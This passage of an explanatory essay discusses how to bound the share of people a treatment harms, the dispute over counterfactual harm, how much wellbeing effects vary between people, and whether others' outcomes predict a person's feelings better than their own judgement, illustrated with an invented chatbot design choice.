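The first term is the share harmed if the two outcomes were unrelated. For users with someone to call, it is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the square root is about 0.22. If the company assumes that the correlation is between 0 and 0.5, then X harms between about 7% (0.18 − 0.5 × 0.22) and 18% of these users. For all users, the range narrows from 3%–33% to about 9%–20%.

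This is how X can be certain to harm some users even where the conditional average effect is positive. For users with someone to call, the success rates allow a correlation of up to about 0.8, and at that value X harms none of them. If the correlation is known to be lower, X must harm some of them.

Wu and colleagues regard the assumption as mild and say that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for the correlation. This is easier to accept for the bottom of the range than for the top. A correlation of at least zero is plausible in most settings, since a patient's general health affects the outcome with and without treatment, and a user with a resilient temperament will tend to feel better either way. But this floor only lowers the upper bound on harm. Concluding that harm is certain also requires a ceiling on the correlation, and no practitioner has ever seen both outcomes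 for the same patient, so the conclusion depends on a guess.

### Harm along different paths

Option X takes away a user's chat and may lead her to call a friend. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) extends the fraction negatively affected to treatments like this, which work partly through an intermediate step (here, the call). Direct harm is the share of people whom the treatment would leave worse off if the intermediate step stayed as it would have been without the treatment. Indirect harm is the share who, given the treatment, are made worse off by the change it causes in the intermediate step.

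The share of people harmed through the direct path and the share harmed through the indirect path don't add up to the share harmed by the treatment as a whole. Yan and colleagues imagine a population split in half. In one half, the direct path harms everyone, but the indirect path undoes the damage. In the other half, the direct path helps everyone, but the indirect path cancels the benefit. Each path therefore harms half the population, although the treatment as a whole harms nobody.

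In the invented example, the intermediate step is the call. A user with nobody to call won't make one under either design, so any harm to her comes directly from losing the chat. Losing the chat might also harm a user with a friend, but the call more than makes up for it. If many users are like the one with a friend, the company might do better with a design that suggests the call and leaves the chat open. It couldn't learn this from the total share harmed, which excludes users who are better off overall.

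Random assignment of X is not enough to bound these shares. To measure the direct harm, the company would need to know how users feel when the chat ends but they make only the calls they would have made if it had continued, a combination it never deliberately sets up for anyone. Yan and colleagues address this by assuming, among other things, that people with the same features and treatment differ in the intermediate step (here, making calls) only for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. The company's test can't support that assumption because it didn't randomise who makes a call.

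### Should harm that nobody can observe guide decisions?

Statisticians disagree about whether this should affect what a doctor or an adviser does. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, separate two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a person does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a person gets a treatment that, on average, leaves people with the same relevant known features worse off. If Ana has someone to call, X can't do her interventionist harm given what the company knows, but it may well do her counterfactual harm.

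Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that decisions should take counterfactual harm into account. They describe a trial in which 10% of patients die on a drug and 10% die on a placebo. The drug might not affect anyone's survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A policymaker may see no difference between these cases. But if the drug also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect that everyone would happily take it in the first case, while in the second the risk of death would deter patients whose pain is bearable.

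They also show that data on what people choose for themselves can sometimes reveal who is at risk. In their main example, a drug has the same results for men and women in a trial: 49% survive with it and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose to take the drug, and 70% of men survive whether they took it or not. The reasoning for men goes as follows:

1. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men. That is everyone who would survive if all men took it, so the men who avoid the drug would all have died on it.
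2. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. That is everyone who would survive if no men took it, so the men who choose the drug would all have died without it.
3. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%.

Women have different survival rates outside the trial, and the same reasoning shows that the drug saves 28% of them and kills none. The trial alone did not show this difference between men and women. Mueller and Pearl add that if doctors could find a marker for the men whom the drug would kill and withhold it from them, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

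The numbers are chosen to make the argument work, and real data would usually only narrow the range. The argument also assumes that a treatment has the same effect on someone who chose it as on someone assigned to it, which is doubtful for an outcome like mood. A user who decides to end the chat may feel better partly because the decision was hers.

### The case for expected outcomes

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Their best argument is that, of all the rules that use the same information about each patient, choosing the option with the better expected outcome leads to the most recoveries. They apply this to the men in Mueller and Pearl's example. Suppose that doctors want to avoid doing harm, so they give the drug only if it saves at least three men for every one it kills. It saves only 49 for every 21 it kills, so they withhold it from all the men, and 21% survive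 when 49% could have. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud say they don't promote either approach, but they also conclude that, in general, more people will die if policymakers try to minimise counterfactual harm. They add that a patient can almost never find out, even afterwards, whether the treatment harmed her in this sense, so nobody could check whether a policy had achieved its aim.

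This is a strong reply to the example of the painkilling drug. A patient who can't tell whether the drug would save her or kill her has a 10% chance of dying whether or not she takes it. Her chances would be the same if the drug had no effect on survival. If she cares about surviving and about pain, and can't find out more, she should take the drug in both cases.

Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is always a fact about what would have happened. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of a good morning whether or not the assistant does X, and the outcome depends on chance events such as noise in the street. If those events are independent in the mornings with and without X, there is a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance that her morning would be good without X and bad with it. X would then count as harming her, although it made no difference to her chances. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal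 Models* (2026) describes such a model, in which the only people harmed are those whose chance of recovery doesn't depend on the treatment. Someone who defines harm as making a person's prospects worse would not count these people as harmed.

Others have objected that caring about counterfactual harm is incoherent. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone forced to play Russian roulette chooses between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. If survival with the safer gun counts half as much when the more dangerous gun would have killed the player, and the two guns' results are independent, then the rule makes the plainly absurd recommendation to choose the more dangerous gun.

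Koch and colleagues reply that similar weights can be reasonable elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between releasing someone before trial and requiring cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of people and causes one for another 12%. A judge might prefer release, even though it leads to slightly more arrests overall, because she gives more weight to harm that the state inflicts. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over the whole set of potential outcomes, but can violate them if defined only over the outcomes that actually happen. The charge of incoherence therefore depends on whether caring about what would have happened is legitimate, which was the original disagreement.

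Koch and colleagues cite an earlier result that the data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is additive, meaning it can be split into separate terms for each potential outcome. Rules that give extra weight to people whom a treatment harms generally can't be split this way, so anyone applying one has to decide without knowing the expected value the decision depends on.

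### What turns on it for an adviser

The two sides often recommend the same policy. Kallus observes that giving each group the option with the better average outcome also minimises the number of people who get the wrong option. So if harming a user by ending her chat is as bad as harming her by letting it continue, minimising the number of people harmed leads to the same policy as maximising good mornings. The disagreement matters only to someone who thinks harm caused by making a change is worse than harm caused by not making it.

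One way to express that view is to subtract a penalty from the average effect:

score = average effect − λ × fraction negatively affected,

and to make the change only if the score is positive. The weight λ is how much extra a harm counts, beyond the loss already included in the average. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case where λ is zero.

Nobody knows what fraction of people are harmed, so an adviser can be sure of a positive score only if λ, the extra weight given to harm, is smaller than the average effect divided by the upper bound on that fraction. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* describes a medical case with an average effect of 28 points and at most 12% of patients harmed, so treatment is justified for any λ up to 2.33. A doctor could therefore count each harm three times as heavily as each benefit and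 still justify treatment.

The invented company's policy is clearly justified for a much smaller range of weights. Giving X to users with someone to call raises the overall success rate by 9 points and harms at most 27% of users, so the policy is clearly justified only for values of λ up to 0.09 / 0.27, or one third. If the company thinks a harm should count double, so that λ is 1, the score could be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.09. More tests of the same kind wouldn't show whether the score is positive. The company would have to defend an assumption about correlation, learn more about its users, or let them decide.

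An adviser who wants to give harm extra weight also has to say what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the company had launched with option X and was now considering whether to let chats continue. With the same users and success rates, that change would harm between 9% and 39% of them. A heavy penalty on harm could therefore favour keeping whichever design came first. This is reasonable for a surgeon deciding whether to operate, because leaving the patient alone really is one of the options. It's harder to say whether keeping a distressed person talking at two in the morning counts as doing nothing.

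Information about the person matters more than either rule. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reanalyze Mueller and Pearl's example as if the doctor knew what each man would choose for himself. Among men who would avoid the drug, taking it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points, so a doctor who looks only at expected outcomes wouldn't give it to them. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that both approaches detect harm in the same cases when researchers can properly combine a trial with data on people's own choices, though the approaches sometimes weigh that harm differently. In this example, a doctor using either approach would save 70% of the men who would avoid the drug by asking them what they wanted.

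The bounds on harm are useful even to someone who rejects counterfactual harm. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) suggests reading them as limits on how much better a doctor's choices could do than treating everybody. If X harms between 3% and 33% of users, then an adviser who always knew the right option could raise the success rate from 66% to somewhere between 69% and 99%. Asking users whether they have someone to call already gets the company to 69%. Perhaps no other question would improve on that, or perhaps Ana could say something that would make the assistant's advice much better.

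For now the assistant can tell Ana that, among people who have someone to call, seven in ten feel better the next morning if the chat ends and six in ten do if it continues. If she knows nothing else that sets her apart from them, that is a good reason to call her friend. But if she asks how likely it is that she would feel better tomorrow if the chat continued but not if it ended, the assistant can only say that the chance is between 0 and 30%.

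## How much do effects on wellbeing differ between people?

The range of 0 to 30% for users like Ana is wide because nobody knows how much the effect of X varies between users. Statisticians call this variation treatment heterogeneity. A trial that measures each person once can only set limits on it, but researchers can estimate it more precisely by measuring the same people many times.

### One slope per person

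*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (Zuidersma, Riese et al., 2020) gives the example of a patient who wants to know whether he generally feels more depressed after seeing his mother-in-law. A survey of other men won't tell him, but he could rate his mood every day for a few months, note the visits, and compare his mood after visits with his mood on other days. Although he is only one person, he can make the answer more precise by recording more days.

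Studies of wellbeing do this with a phone app that prompts people several times a day. For each person, the researchers fit a line:

mood at one moment = usual mood + slope × exposure at that moment + everything else.

A person's slope measures how far their mood departs from its usual level when they have more of some exposure, such as visits, time on social media or long chats. Both the slope and the usual mood can differ between people. The slope averages over many moments, so it doesn't reveal the effect on any one night, which nobody can observe. It is also only an association unless the exposure is assigned at random. For example, a patient who visits his mother-in-law on Sundays may feel worse on those days because he dreads Mondays.

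Personal slopes are very noisy. Suppose the company picked between the two designs at random every night, and Ana rated 40 mornings, 20 after each design. Suppose also that her own chances of a good morning are 60% if the chat continues and 70% under X. The standard error of her estimated difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.15,

or 15 points, for a true difference of 10. If every user had exactly the same chances as Ana, about one in five would still have more good mornings after the long chats. A company that counted those people would think it had found a group whom X harms.

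The company could find out how much of the variation is real, because the variance from chance adds to the true variance. In the invented example, nine in ten users gain 10 points and the rest lose 30, which gives the true effects a standard deviation of 12 points (if everyone within each group has the same chances). Estimates based on 40 nights per user would then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 15²), or about 19 points, compared with 15 from chance alone. With thousands of users, the company could easily detect the difference. It would then know that X affects people differently, but not yet whom X harms.

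Researchers usually estimate the variation between people and each person's slope together. Marciano, Driver and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*, place such models between fitting a single set of numbers to everybody and treating each person as unrelated to everyone else, which generally takes a lot of data per person. Their model gives each adolescent separate numbers but assumes that adolescents resemble each other to a degree estimated from the data. This is partial pooling applied to people instead of groups, so someone who sends in few reports gets a slope close to the average.

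### When the pattern between people runs the other way

Many studies compare people with each other instead of estimating the effect for each person. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (Lundh, 2023) describes a review of 39 longitudinal studies from leading psychology journals. These studies typically began with a question about individuals, answered it with group statistics, and then went back to discussing individuals without explaining the switch.

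Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, use typing to illustrate how a pattern across people can mislead when applied to one person. People who type faster make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Advising a poor typist to type faster, based on the first pattern, would therefore lead her to make more mistakes.

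The company could make the same mistake about long chats. Say Ben is rarely upset, chats for 10 minutes a night and rates his mornings 7 out of 10 on average. Ana chats for 40 minutes a night, and her mornings average 4. Across users, longer chats go with worse mornings. Yet Ben and Ana might each wake up half a point happier than usual after chatting for 10 minutes longer than usual. An analyst with data from only one night would recommend shorter chats to both.

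Patterns between people are sure to match patterns within a person only if the process is ergodic, which requires the averages, variances and relations between variables to be the same for everybody and stay the same over time. Otherwise, Zuidersma and colleagues explain, an association in the group may be weaker, stronger, absent or reversed in one of its members. They note that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 people individually found that the relation between cortisol and mood varied greatly from person to person.

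Hardly anything about human moods could meet that standard exactly, so it matters more how far real data miss it. Fisher and colleagues took six existing datasets in which people had reported their feelings, or worn heart monitors, on many occasions. They arranged each dataset as a grid with a column for every person and a row for every occasion. A correlation along a row compares different people at one moment, and a correlation down a column follows one person over time. They then compared the two kinds of correlation for nine pairs of variables, three of which appear here:

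| Pair of variables | Average correlation between people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation across moments | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Fear and avoiding activities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Positive and negative feelings (patients with personality disorders) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

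The average correlations agreed for four of the nine pairs and disagreed for five. For all nine, the correlations varied much more from person to person than from moment to moment, with standard deviations 2.1 to 4 times as large. (The paper's abstract calls this a difference in variance, but the ratios are of standard deviations.) In the last row of the table, positive and negative feelings rose together in some patients and moved in opposite directions in others, even though the two averages are almost the same. A researcher who checked only the averages would wrongly conclude that the group represents its members well.

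Chance explains little of this spread. In the first dataset, people sent in about 130 reports each. With that many independent reports, a correlation of 0.47 would typically be off by 0.07, far less than the spread of 0.23. Reports made close together are not independent, but when Fisher and colleagues removed the dependence, the spread only fell to 0.22.

For most of the pairs, though, people differed more in the strength of the relation than in its direction. Almost everyone took less pleasure in things when they felt more depressed than usual. The relation between fear and avoidance varied more, and Lundh notes that a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they feared it. These findings are also all correlations between one feeling or bodily measure and another, so they show that a group's pattern can misdescribe its members, but not that any option helps one person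 and harms another.

### Adolescents and social media

Social media use is closer to the case of the assistant, because people can do more or less of it and others advise them about it. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) followed 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Dutch secondary school for one week. Six times a day, an app prompted them to report how happy they felt at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how long they had spent on their three favourite platforms in the past hour. They reported active use, such as sending messages or posting, separately from passive use, such as reading messages or watching other people's stories. The pupils completed 2,155 reports, or about 35 each.

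On average, the adolescents were not detectably happier or unhappier after passive social media use, but individual associations ranged from −0.24 to 0.68. Beyens and colleagues counted values between −0.10 and 0.10 as little or no association. By that measure, 46% of the adolescents felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse and 44% felt about the same. If these associations were causal, a school that told all its pupils to stop scrolling would be giving bad advice to nearly half of them and good advice to a tenth.

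Later studies usually cite that result, but it is less certain than it sounds. The percentages are based on 61 adolescents, so the 10% who felt worse are six people, and the association was weak for four of them. A correlation from 35 reports is typically off by about 0.17 through chance, more than the 0.10 that separates one category from the next. Fitting a model to everybody at once reduces this problem but can't remove it for people near a cut-off.

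The variation also appeared in only some of the analyses. Beyens and colleagues compared models with and without personal slopes six times, for use of any platform, Instagram and WhatsApp, each measured first as use or no use and then by minutes. Personal slopes improved the fit significantly in two of the six. One was use of any platform, where the variation was in passive use, though a standard model-selection criterion that penalises complexity more heavily slightly favoured the model without personal slopes. The other was minutes of Instagram use, where 74% of adolescents showed little or no association with passive use, 17% a positive one and 9% a negative one. Spending longer reading WhatsApp messages was associated with feeling better, and the researchers found no sign that this association differed between adolescents. They suggest that WhatsApp is mostly private chat with friends,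 while Instagram can provoke either envy or inspiration. The amount of variation between people can therefore differ greatly even between similar activities.

The pupils' phone use was not randomly assigned either, and mood can affect use as well as follow from it. Marciano and colleagues recorded the phone use of 82 adolescents in Switzerland for up to 45 days, rather than relying on their own estimates. When the adolescents felt better, they later spent more time on their phones. Frequent use also predicted higher wellbeing the next day, but the association was tiny (0.04 on a standardised scale). For many of the adolescents, the associations in both directions were close to zero.

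### The same person six months later

If some people reliably feel worse after scrolling, it would make sense to identify them and advise them separately. Researchers had already begun to sort adolescents into those whom social media helps, those whom it harms and those whom it doesn't affect. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) checked whether adolescents stay in the same group over time. They followed 297 Dutch adolescents for three weeks in late 2019 and another three in June 2020, prompting them six times a day. Each adolescent completed about 97 reports in the first wave and 73 in the second. The researchers estimated the effect of time spent on social media for each adolescent in each wave, then correlated the two sets of estimates.

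The effect of social media on an adolescent's happiness in November barely predicted its effect in June (r = 0.11, p = 0.055). The correlation between the two waves was 0.25 for effects on self-esteem and 0.05 for effects on feeling close to friends. Happiness itself was quite stable, with a correlation of 0.73, so adolescents who were happier than others in November were mostly still happier in June.

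Pouwels and colleagues also sorted the adolescents by whether the effect on them was positive, negative or absent, counting standardised effects smaller than 0.05 as absent. For happiness, 51% changed category between the waves, 35% towards a more positive effect and 16% towards a more negative one. Another 40% showed no effect either time, 6% a positive effect both times, and 3% a negative effect both times. The researchers suggest that stable factors may account for about half of the variation in effects, because about half of the adolescents stayed in the same category. This estimate seems much too high. Many people will land in the largest category twice by chance, and a correlation of 0.11 means that effects in the first wave account for about 1% of the variance in effects in the second.

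The true stability could be higher than the observed correlation of 0.11, for three reasons. The Netherlands had its first Covid lockdown between the waves, and the way the app asked about social media also changed. The most important reason is measurement error. An effect estimated from 97 reports by one adolescent is typically off by about 0.10, while the estimated effects had a standard deviation of only 0.07 in the first wave, after pooling. Noise weakens a correlation in proportion to its share of the variance. If half of the variance in each wave was noise, the true correlation would be 0.22. If four fifths was noise, it would be 0.55.

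Either the adolescents' responses really changed or three weeks of reports was too little data to tell the adolescents apart, and probably both are true. Neither explanation justifies giving someone a permanent label. There may be no stable type of person who does badly with social media, or the type may be so rare or so hard to detect that most people given the label would not belong to it. Pouwels and colleagues warn against basing personal interventions on a single three-week study.

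The two explanations call for different remedies. If the variation is noise, the company should collect more reports or rely more heavily on the average. If people really change, even a large amount of old data becomes misleading, and the company should ask again. In the invented example, the effect depends on the user's circumstances rather than a trait. A user who has just moved to a new city has nobody to call and loses 30 points under X. Six months later she has made friends, and the same design gains her 10. A model trained on her spring data would predict that she does badly when chats end, so it would keep her talking in the autumn, when she would be better off calling a friend.

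### The sceptics in medicine

Medical statisticians have long argued about how much treatment effects differ between people, and some doubt that they differ much at all. They point out that outcomes can vary between patients even when the effect of treatment doesn't. Suppose that patients with depression improve by 10 points on average on a placebo, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a drug adds exactly 2 points for every patient. If we count anyone who improves by at least 12 points as a responder, 50% of patients respond to the drug and 34% to the placebo. Yet the drug helps the patients who don't respond as much as those who do. The two groups differ only in how much they would have improved on the placebo.

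Treatment effects may vary substantially between people, but response rates can't show that they do. In *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects*, Gabler, Duan and colleagues (2009) admit that nobody knows how common varying effects are, but take the highly variable response rates for many conditions as a sign that the variation is substantial. They quote a drug company executive who said, "Our drugs don't work on most patients".

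A better test compares how widely outcomes spread in the two arms of a trial. If each patient's outcome on the drug is the placebo outcome plus an individual effect, then

variance on drug = variance on placebo + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of placebo outcome and effect.

If an antidepressant's effects vary between patients, and are unrelated to how those patients would have done on placebo, outcomes must vary more on the drug than on placebo. *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* (Siegel, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier analyses of antidepressant trials found roughly equal variation in the two arms, and that some researchers concluded that patients don't differ in how they respond to antidepressants. If they are right, each patient gets roughly the average benefit, about two points on a standard depression scale, and there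 is no hidden group that benefits greatly.

Siegel and colleagues object that the covariance between placebo response and drug effect need not be zero. A patient who would recover on a placebo has little left to gain from a drug, so the drug may help most the patients who would improve least on placebo. Suppose half of patients improve by 15 points on placebo and half by 5, and the drug moves a fifth of all patients from the lower group to the upper. The average improvement rises from 10 to 12 points. The drug's effect is 10 points for that fifth and zero for everyone else, but the standard deviation falls from 5 to about 4.6, so comparing the spreads would show no sign that the effect varies.

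Even a weak negative correlation between patients' outcomes on placebo and the drug's effect on them can hide a lot of variation in that effect. If placebo outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 and effects have a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of −0.2 makes the two arms spread equally. If the effects are normally distributed with an average benefit of 2 points, about one patient in six would then do worse on the drug. Equal spreads rule out very large variation in effects that is unrelated to how patients would have done on placebo, but they don't rule out variation that would matter to a patient.

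Siegel and colleagues propose a different test. They rank the patients in each arm by how much they improved, and compare patients at the same rank, such as the 25th percentile on the drug with the 25th percentile on placebo. If the drug helped everyone equally, the gap would be about the same at every rank, so they check whether it varies more than chance could explain. Across 11 psychiatric datasets with 23 drug arms, they found no variation in trials of antipsychotics for schizophrenia, and some in a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine (p = 0.034). They didn't correct for testing 23 arms, which would be expected to produce about one such result by chance. Their evidence is stronger for dasotraline, a drug tested for binge eating, because a second trial showed the same pattern at both doses.

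The test has weaknesses. It simulates bell-shaped outcomes to judge whether the gaps could be due to chance, but the placebo patients in the first dasotraline trial appeared to fall into two clusters, which could make gaps look unusual even if the drug helped everyone equally. More importantly, the patients at a given rank in the drug and placebo arms are different people. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a doctor could tell a patient that half of those who start venlafaxine benefit substantially and half get nothing beyond placebo. That would follow only if each patient would have the same rank in either arm, which no trial that gives each patient one treatment can show. Uneven gaps show that the effect isn't identical for everyone, but not what share of patients benefit or who they are.

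Effects might vary in size between people but not often change direction. Gabler and colleagues distinguish the two, and say that effects which help some groups and harm others "may be uncommon". They give no evidence for this, and their own survey suggests that researchers had not looked very hard. They examined 319 randomised trials published in five leading medical journals in 1994, 1999 and 2004. Only 29% tested whether the effect differed between kinds of patient. Another 28% reported results for subgroups without testing the difference, and 44% did neither. Half of the trials had 262 participants or fewer. Even if a trial of that size had recorded who had a friend to call, the usual test for a difference would detect a reversal as large as the one in the invented example only about half the time.

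In that example, X has the opposite effect on one group of the company's users from the one it has on everyone else. Still, the sceptics are right that most options may not be like that. Reversals seem more plausible when an option depends on something that only some people have. For example, advice to call a friend depends on having a friend to call, whereas a pill already contains its active ingredient.

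### What a chatbot trial can detect

The evidence on AI systems is newer and consists mostly of averages. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

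By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. At equal daily use, people who talked to either voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot, so which design was better depends on the welfare proxy. Even these comparisons are not purely random, because they adjust for daily use, which the design itself changed, with participants talking for longer when the chatbot had a voice.

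People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. The advantages of voice also shrank with heavier use. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, and averaged between 1 and 28 minutes a day. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but not for a bad fortnight during the study that might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to use the chatbot.

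Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, and the coefficients for socialising and emotional dependence were 0.87 and 0.76. Lonely people mostly stayed lonely, which would be true even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, so these figures aren't evidence that chatbots are worse for lonely people. Showing that the effect depends on the starting state requires comparing lonely people who got one version of the chatbot with lonely people who got another, then checking whether the gap differs from the gap among people who weren't lonely. The same caution applies to the exploratory finding that people with stronger tendencies to become attached ended up lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it.

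Because the experiment assigned participants at random, it could detect an average effect of voice among lonely users, if that effect was large enough. It couldn't detect how any one participant's response differed from the average, because each participant used only one version. The studies of adolescents are better suited to measuring these individual differences.

| Studies | Who or what decided the exposure | Comparisons within one person | What they can detect |
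|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens, Pouwels, Marciano and their colleagues | The adolescents themselves | Many | Personal associations, which may not be effects |
| Trials that Siegel and colleagues analysed | Chance | None | Whether the effect differs somewhere in the population |
| Fang and colleagues | Chance for the version and topic, participants for extra time | None between versions | Differences in effect between recorded groups |

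To measure how much effects differ between people, a study would have to randomise the exposure and repeat it within each person, as single-person trials do. The company could do this with option X, since it can randomly assign each user a design every night and ask about the next morning. This works less well for outcomes that change slowly. In the data that Marciano and colleagues collected, how an adolescent felt on one day strongly predicted how they felt the next (0.82), and the link was still 0.26 after a week, so one day's chat could easily affect the next day's rating as well. Loneliness changes even more slowly, so a user's loneliness under one design would carry over into the next. For the outcomes that matter most over a lifetime, the company could therefore only compare her with other people.

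## When do other people's outcomes predict better than a person's own judgement?

People often predict their own feelings badly, so asking Ana how she expects to feel tomorrow may be less accurate than comparing her with other people. This can be true even though she knows her friends, her moods and what sort of day she has had, while the company knows little more than her age and when she opened the app. In several lines of research, a stranger's experience or a simple formula has predicted what would happen to someone better than that person or an expert could.

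### One stranger's report

The seventeenth-century writer François de La Rochefoucauld advised people to find out how happy others are with a thing before setting their hearts on it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) describes two experiments that tested a version of this advice on undergraduates.

In one experiment, 33 women each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the design. Some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then received the other kind of information, so everyone began the date knowing the same things. The abstract counts 25 women, not 33, presumably because the first woman to meet each man supplied a report but had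 no earlier one to use. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), predictions based on the other woman's report had errors 49% smaller than those based on the photograph and profile.

In the other experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they believed a peer would use to sort them into a positive, neutral or negative personality type. Half read descriptions of the three types and predicted how they would feel about each verdict. The rest learned only how one student from a separate group of 25 had felt after getting the negative verdict. Everyone then got the negative verdict. The students who knew only the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings with 63% less error than those who had read the descriptions.

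Most people did not expect these results. After their dates, 75% of the women thought the photograph and profile would have helped them predict more accurately, and 84% thought so about a future date with a different man. The researchers also described the second experiment to 63 other students, and most of them expected the written descriptions to be more useful.

Gilbert and Wilson (2009), in *Why the brain talks to itself*, explain why imagination misleads people. To predict how an event will feel, a person imagines it, notices how that makes her feel now, and bases her forecast on that feeling. If she imagines the event wrongly, her forecast will be wrong too. Another person's report avoids this problem because that person has lived through the real event. Imagination can sometimes improve, though. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe research in which exercises that drew attention to how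 people adapt reduced errors in predicting how poor health would feel.

The effects in Gilbert's experiments are large, but the groups were small, with probably about a dozen women on each side of the first comparison. People who read someone else's reaction may also have shifted their own towards it, which would make it look like a better predictor than it was. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* says that the participants were Harvard undergraduates and that the reports came from other undergraduates. The experiments therefore did not test whether one person's reaction predicts that of someone with a very different life, such as a student and a night-shift nurse.

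In follow-up work summarised on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers found the same result in a Korean sample. They also found that people expected a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, but the two were equally useful. That suggests either that people react to such events in much the same way or that friends are hardly more alike than strangers.

According to Gilbert and his co-authors, another person's report of an event predicts better than imagination when people differ little from each other and imagine the event badly, and worse when they differ a lot and imagine it well. They add that nobody knows which case is more typical of everyday life. Bownds (2009) reproduces this qualification in a blog post named after their paper, *The surprising power of neighborly advice*.

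Suppose that users rate their mornings after option X out of 100, and that their ratings have a standard deviation of σ. If Ana predicts her own morning from one random user's rating, her guess can be wrong because either of them is unusual, so for a typical pair of users

average squared error = 2σ².

If she uses the average of many ratings, the expected squared error falls to σ². With σ = 15, she would typically be off by about 21 points with one report and 15 with the average. If her own guesses are typically off by 25 points, she should trust either of these over herself. But suppose she has nobody to call, and her morning will be 40 points worse than the average. The average is then off by 40 points and a single report by about 43. Her own guess, still typically off by 25, is now more accurate than either, but only because other people's ratings have become worse predictors of her feelings.

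Gilbert believes that people overestimate how much they differ. Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports Gilbert's prediction that if two random people ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%, since everybody prefers ice cream to gall-bladder surgery. That may well be true, but people usually want advice about options that are much closer together, such as strawberry or chocolate ice cream, and Gilbert accepts that people differ about those. He also says that other people's reports are a poor guide where reactions vary widely, though he thinks such cases are rare.

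Gilbert was less sure about marriage. He told Time that his first wife couldn't predict very well what his current wife would experience, because he is a different husband now. Then he laughed and said he was almost certainly falling for the biases he studies.

### Formulas against experts

A company that predicts how Ana will feel would normally use many people's outcomes, not one stranger's. Psychologists were already arguing in the 1940s about whether such statistics apply to individuals. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending if 80% of such delinquents do. Allport thought each delinquent was certain either to reoffend or not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. When doctors made a similar complaint, the epidemiologist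 Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be worthless too.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl turned the argument into a test. An expert and a formula use the same information about the same people to predict an outcome with only a few possible values, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. The better predictor is the one that is right more often.

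The earliest study Meehl found dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. Burgess checked each man's record for 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and gave him one point for each factor present. He predicted success for anyone with at least ten points, then compared these predictions with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists.

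| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the score made a prediction for everyone.

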